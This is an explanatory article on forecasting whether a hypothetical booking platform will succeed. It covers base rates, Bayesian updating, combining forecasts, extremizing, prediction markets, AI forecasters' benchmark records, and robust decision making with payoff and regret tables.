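If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues compared this calculation with their forecasters' probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but most of those who began at 10% or more did not raise them as much as the calculation implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number.

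The formula is doubtful for a platform, though, because the chance changes from year to year. A service that has failed to grow for three years has usually lost many of its early users and the businesses that joined to reach them. The firm could still estimate probabilities for 2029, 2032 and "ever", and check whether the three are consistent.

### Step three: start from a base rate and update on the source

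The first two parts of the chain give Parley a 27% chance of ever reaching 20 million users. This seems too high given the base rate, since the BCG Henderson Institute's survival study found that fewer than 15% of business ecosystems last. Suppose the firm starts from 15% and then reads an enthusiastic article by a well-known technology commentator. How much should the article change the firm's estimate?

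That depends on how often the commentator praises platforms that later fail. Suppose a search of old articles shows praise for 90% of eventual successes and 60% of eventual failures. Out of 1,000 platforms like Parley, 150 will succeed and the commentator will praise 135 of them. Another 850 will fail and the commentator will praise 510 of those. Bayes' rule divides the praised successes by everything the commentator praised:

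$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.9}{0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.135}{0.645} \approx 0.21$$

The article raises the estimate only from 15% to 21%. A quicker way to calculate this is to convert the probability to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of successes that receive praise divided by the share of failures that do. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

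A lack of praise from the same commentator would be more informative. The commentator fails to praise 10% of successes and 40% of failures, a ratio of 0.25, so it would lower the estimated chance of success from 15% to about 4%.

The table applies the rule to other statements, again with invented rates.

| Statement | How often before a success | How often before a failure | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 15% |
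|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parley's founder says it will succeed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 15% |
| The commentator praises it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 21% |
| A rival admits that its customers are moving to Parley | 30% | 5% | 6 | 51% |
| Parley's founder admits that users are leaving | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 3% |

Vendors praise their products whether or not those products will succeed, so a vendor's praise, even if sincere, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of success. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence because people rarely make one without a good factual reason.

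It can be hard to tell what a forecaster's interest is. In August 2026 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI systems had come close to matching the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) discloses working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he could gain from this claim even though it seems to go against his interest as a human forecaster. His reversal is still some evidence, though less than it would be from someone with nothing to gain.

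Selection also weakens success stories as evidence. At a conference on prediction markets, Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) met a start-up founder who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of betting. Alexander believed the claim. Even if it is true, a reader needs to know how many other people tried the same thing and lost their money, since they had less reason to mention it at a conference.

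Some sources deserve much more weight than the invented commentator. Tetlock and colleagues count how often their forecasters gave a probability above or below 50%, which is enough to calculate likelihood ratios. Specialists in nuclear proliferation went above 50% in 51 of the 69 cases where the country became a declared nuclear power by the date in question, and in only 15 of the 789 cases where it didn't, a ratio of about 39. The ratio for other forecasters was about 19. A source with the specialists' record would raise an estimate from 15% to 87%. These ratios are rough, though, because the 69 cases came from only three countries.

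Several enthusiastic articles are stronger evidence than one only if the writers gathered their information independently. Two independent commentators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate of 15% to 28%. If both had rewritten the same press release, they should count as one source, which would raise the estimate only to 21%.

The firm has read one article, so it uses 21% for the chance that Parley ever reaches 20 million users. It multiplies this by the 0.4 for the date and gets about 8%, a little below the 11% from step two.

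#### The reference class problem

A critic could reply that the 15% is arbitrary because Parley belongs to many groups, including business ecosystems, AI services and start-ups with famous founders, and each group has its own success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. We can't tell from these figures whether an English person with tuberculosis should go.

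The choice of which cases to count can change the base rate enormously. In 1988, Tetlock and colleagues listed 21 countries that had a nuclear weapons programme, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. By 2022, three of them (14%) had declared themselves nuclear powers. If the researchers had listed 200 countries, including Iceland and Fiji, the same three would have made up 1.5%.

| Comparison group for Parley | Base rate | After the commentator's praise |
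|---|---|---|
| Every new app that takes bookings | 3% | 4% |
| Business ecosystems | 15% | 21% |
| Ecosystems that already have paying customers | 30% | 39% |

The first and last base rates are invented, but they show that the choice of group can matter far more than the commentator's opinion. A narrower group resembles Parley more closely but contains fewer cases, so its success rate is less certain. The firm can at least choose its groups before looking up their success rates, and repeat the calculation for more than one. If two reasonable groups lead to different decisions, the firm doesn't know enough to rely on a single number.

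This problem also affects people who refuse to use base rates. Someone who says Parley is the next Facebook has chosen a reference class whose only member is Facebook.

### Step four: combine several people's forecasts

The average of several forecasts is usually better than a typical individual forecast. Suppose one person gives Parley a 10% chance of success and another gives it 50%. If Parley fails, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.09. If it succeeds, their scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while the average forecast scores 0.49. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.04 either way. This gain comes from the squaring in the Brier score and grows with the disagreement between forecasters. The average forecast may still score worse than the better forecaster.

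In practice the gain depends on whether people make different mistakes. If $n$ forecasters have unbiased errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If ten forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts removes 90% of the variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only 45%, and no number of extra forecasters can raise that above half. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, recommend combining diverse methods and note that the best entries in M4, a large forecasting competition, combined several. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasters, adds that a weak forecaster who makes unusual mistakes can improve a group more than a stronger one who repeats what the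 others think.

Tetlock and colleagues found that combined forecasts beat both the average individual and a forecast based on the true frequency of events, which nobody could have known in advance. The gain was largest for the 25-year forecasts. A method that estimates how much separate information each person has did better than simple averaging at 5 and 10 years, but slightly worse at 25. The researchers suggest that people disagree about the near future partly because they know different things, but disagree about the distant future mostly because they are guessing.

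#### Weighting and extremizing

Tetlock also helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. In their book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock said the project gave extra weight to the people with the best records and "extremized" the group's average by moving it further from 50%.

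Past records help because a large group that includes many poor forecasters can do worse than a small group of good ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament. A team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind.

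Extremizing is less intuitive. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes the event twice as likely to happen as not. Each of them says 67%, and so does their average. But someone who saw all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by two three times and get 8 to 1, or 89%. The average is too cautious because nobody in the group has seen everything. A common correction for an average $p$ is

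$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

with $a$ greater than 1. If $a = 2$, an average of 66% becomes 79%. If all three people had seen the same piece of evidence, 67% would have been right and the correction would make it worse.

For a new platform, the formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the booking firm collects five forecasts of the rewritten claim (4%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20%), which average 10%. Giving double weight to the two people with the best records, who said 6% and 8%, lowers the average to 9%. Extremizing with $a = 2$ would then lower it to 1%. But the base rate for the whole claim is only 15% × 0.4, or 6%, so on balance the group thinks Parley is more promising than a typical platform. If the five people have separate evidence, combining it should give a figure above 9%. The elaborate method that Tetlock and colleagues tested avoids this mistake by measuring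 from the base rate instead of from 50%.

Long horizons are another reason to be careful about extremizing. *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (Axios, 2024) reports on a New York Fed analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts. Forecasters did fairly well in the near term but were overconfident about the world a year or two ahead. Extremizing would make overconfident forecasts worse, so the firm leaves its estimate at 9%.

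#### Whether short-term skill lasts

Weighting forecasters by their track records assumes that skill on old questions carries over to the new one. Muehlhauser points out that most of the Good Judgment Project's questions covered one to six months, so its results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn how short-term accuracy relates to medium-term accuracy once its tournament's forecasts for 2030 can be scored.

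The closest evidence again comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. On nuclear questions, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 over all three horizons, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency would have scored about 0.08. On whether countries' borders would change, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no clear difference. As the horizon lengthened, accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

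Some people can therefore forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. But the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance. A platform can change much faster, gaining hundreds of millions of users in three years or closing in two. A good short-term record is a sensible reason to give someone's forecast about Parley double weight, but not to ignore everyone else's.

#### Prediction markets

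A prediction market combines forecasts by letting people trade on them. A contract might pay $1 if Parley reaches 20 million users by the end of 2029 and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 9 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 9%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes how the incentive to profit brings traders' information into the price. Someone who knows that Parley is about to sign a large salon chain can profit by buying the contract, which raises the price.

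Prediction market prices are hard to beat as forecasts when many people trade. They are less useful for forecasting a small platform several years ahead, because few people may bother to trade and their money is locked up until the contract ends. If savings accounts pay 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in three years is worth only 89 cents today. When hardly anyone trades a contract, an enthusiast with a few thousand dollars could move its price.

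#### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast many questions about as well as skilled people do. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an early sign of this, reports that a system that searches for news and combines several of its own forecasts matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone.

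In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. No AI had done so before, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

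Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had shown that teams do better than individuals. By the test in step three, criticism of AI from a company that sells human forecasts tells us little by itself. But the company also cites a finding from the people who run the benchmark, who had no obvious reason to invent a problem with it. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes them as saying that the language model GPT-4.5 often copied the market prices it had been shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

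Some forecasting systems may do a lot of work only to copy the price they are given. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of them did worse than the price they had been given and that none clearly did better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

The Metaculus tournament is a fresher test, because its professionals forecast the same new questions as the bots. Wilson reports how far the best bots trailed them:

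| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less. The summer difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

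All of this concerns questions that people could settle within months. An AI system built in 2026 can't yet have a score on a three-year forecast, so its record has the same limitation as a superforecaster's. The booking firm can count a good AI forecaster as one skilled member of its group. It shouldn't count ten runs of one model as ten people, or count a market price and an AI forecast copied from it as two separate forecasts.

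AI may be most useful to the firm in step three. De Neufville thinks AI systems' main advantage is how quickly they can research historical base rates, doing in half an hour what would take a person a week. An AI could look up what became of several hundred earlier booking services, including the forgotten ones, and the firm could check a sample of its results.

### Step five: choose an action that works in many futures

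The firm now has an estimate of 9%, but the figure is hard to defend because reasonable changes to the chain or the reference class would give anything from 2% to 20%. The firm also can't do much with a probability alone. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

The firm can stay out, run a small trial with a few salons and expand only if Parley grows, or rebuild its whole product now. The table gives invented profits and losses, in millions of dollars, relative to a world without Parley.

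| Option | Parley fails | Parley succeeds | Expected value at 9% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | −4 | −0.36 | 19 |
| Small trial, then expand | −1 | 8 | −0.19 | 7 |
| Rebuild now | −10 | 15 | −7.75 | 10 |

The expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For the trial, that is 0.91 × (−1) + 0.09 × 8 = −0.19. All three expected values are negative because Parley is mostly a threat to the firm, but the trial has the smallest expected loss.

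Regret is how much less an option earns than the best option would have earned in the same future. If Parley succeeds, the best option is rebuilding, which earns 15. Staying out loses 4, so its regret is 19. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is also the trial. This rule doesn't require probabilities.

The two rules give the same answer here, but they can differ. Suppose a consultant persuades the firm that rebuilding would earn $20 million if Parley succeeds, rather than $15 million. The trial's largest regret rises to $12 million, and minimax regret then favors rebuilding, even though rebuilding would still lose more than $7 million on average at a 9% chance of success. Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, an unlikely success counts as much as a likely failure, and anyone who exaggerates the payoff can change the result. Expected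 value is less sensitive to such exaggeration, but it depends on a probability the firm doesn't trust.

A more useful calculation finds the range of probabilities over which each option is best. If $p$ is the chance that Parley succeeds, the trial beats staying out when

$$-1(1-p) + 8p > -4p$$

which is true when $p$ is above 1/13, or about 8%. The same method shows that rebuilding beats the trial only when $p$ is above 56%. No version of the estimate comes near 56%, so the firm can rule out rebuilding without settling on a number. The choice between the trial and staying out is closer. If the true chance is 5%, the trial costs about $350,000 more than staying out, on average. If it is 20%, the trial is better by $1.6 million. The firm loses little by running the trial even if its estimate is somewhat too high.

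The trial is a staged investment, in which a firm spends a small amount to learn something before deciding whether to spend more. This works only if the trial reveals how Parley is doing and the firm can still join later on good terms. Network effects can make joining late less profitable, because salons that join early may win the customers and keep them. If joining late would earn the firm 2 instead of 8, the trial would be worth running only if Parley's chance of success was above 14%.

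#### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, whose definition of deep uncertainty appeared at the start, developed a method called robust decision making that does this with thousands of futures instead of two. Analysts begin with several plans and use a computer to test each one under many combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to handle those conditions, and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

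The booking firm could do a small version of this in a spreadsheet, varying how fast Parley grows, what fee it charges and how many salons want it. Suppose the trial does well in most combinations but badly when Parley grows quickly and then doubles its fee, because by then the firm's customers depend on Parley. The firm could prepare for that without forecasting the fee, either by keeping its own booking page running or by asking for a contract that limits what Parley can charge.

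The method is limited because somebody still has to choose the range of futures, and a future nobody thinks of can't affect the result. A plan that works in 90% of the simulated futures doesn't have a 90% chance of working, because the futures aren't equally likely.

#### Rare successes

Someone who starts from a 15% base rate will say "probably not" about nearly every new platform, including the few that become enormous. An investor could reasonably object that those few are the ones that matter. But a platform that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth investing in. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 20 platforms, and each has an independent 5% chance of returning $50 million. Any one of them will probably fail, but there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the expected return is $50 million on the $20 million invested.

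The difference between a 5% chance and a 1% chance matters, but it barely changes a forecaster's Brier score. If the platform succeeds, the two forecasts score 0.90 and 0.98. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare events with very large consequences. Under this score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the platform succeeds, the penalty is 3.0 for the 5% forecast, 4.6 for the 1% forecast, and infinite for a forecast of 0%.

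A sceptic who dismisses every new platform risks looking worse than everyone else if one succeeds. Forecasts of nuclear war carry the same risk. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had.

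#### Whether every uncertainty has a probability

Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a probability is always available. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person would accept. Anyone can have a degree of belief about Parley, however little they know. These beliefs have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives Parley a 60% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of failing should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it succeeds, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it fails. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and is certain to return only $1.

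The payoff table strengthens this argument. A firm that runs the trial is acting as if Parley's chance were between 8% and 56%, so its decision implies a forecast even if it never states a probability.

Consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. One person could give Parley a 2% chance and another 40%, and both could avoid every bet that is certain to lose. The bets people accept may also show only a range for their beliefs. The firm's choice of a trial is consistent with a belief of 10% or 50%, and the firm may have no more exact belief than that. If so, it gains little by arguing over whether 9% should be 11%. It would do better to find out whether the chance is above 8%, perhaps by asking a few dozen salons whether they would join.
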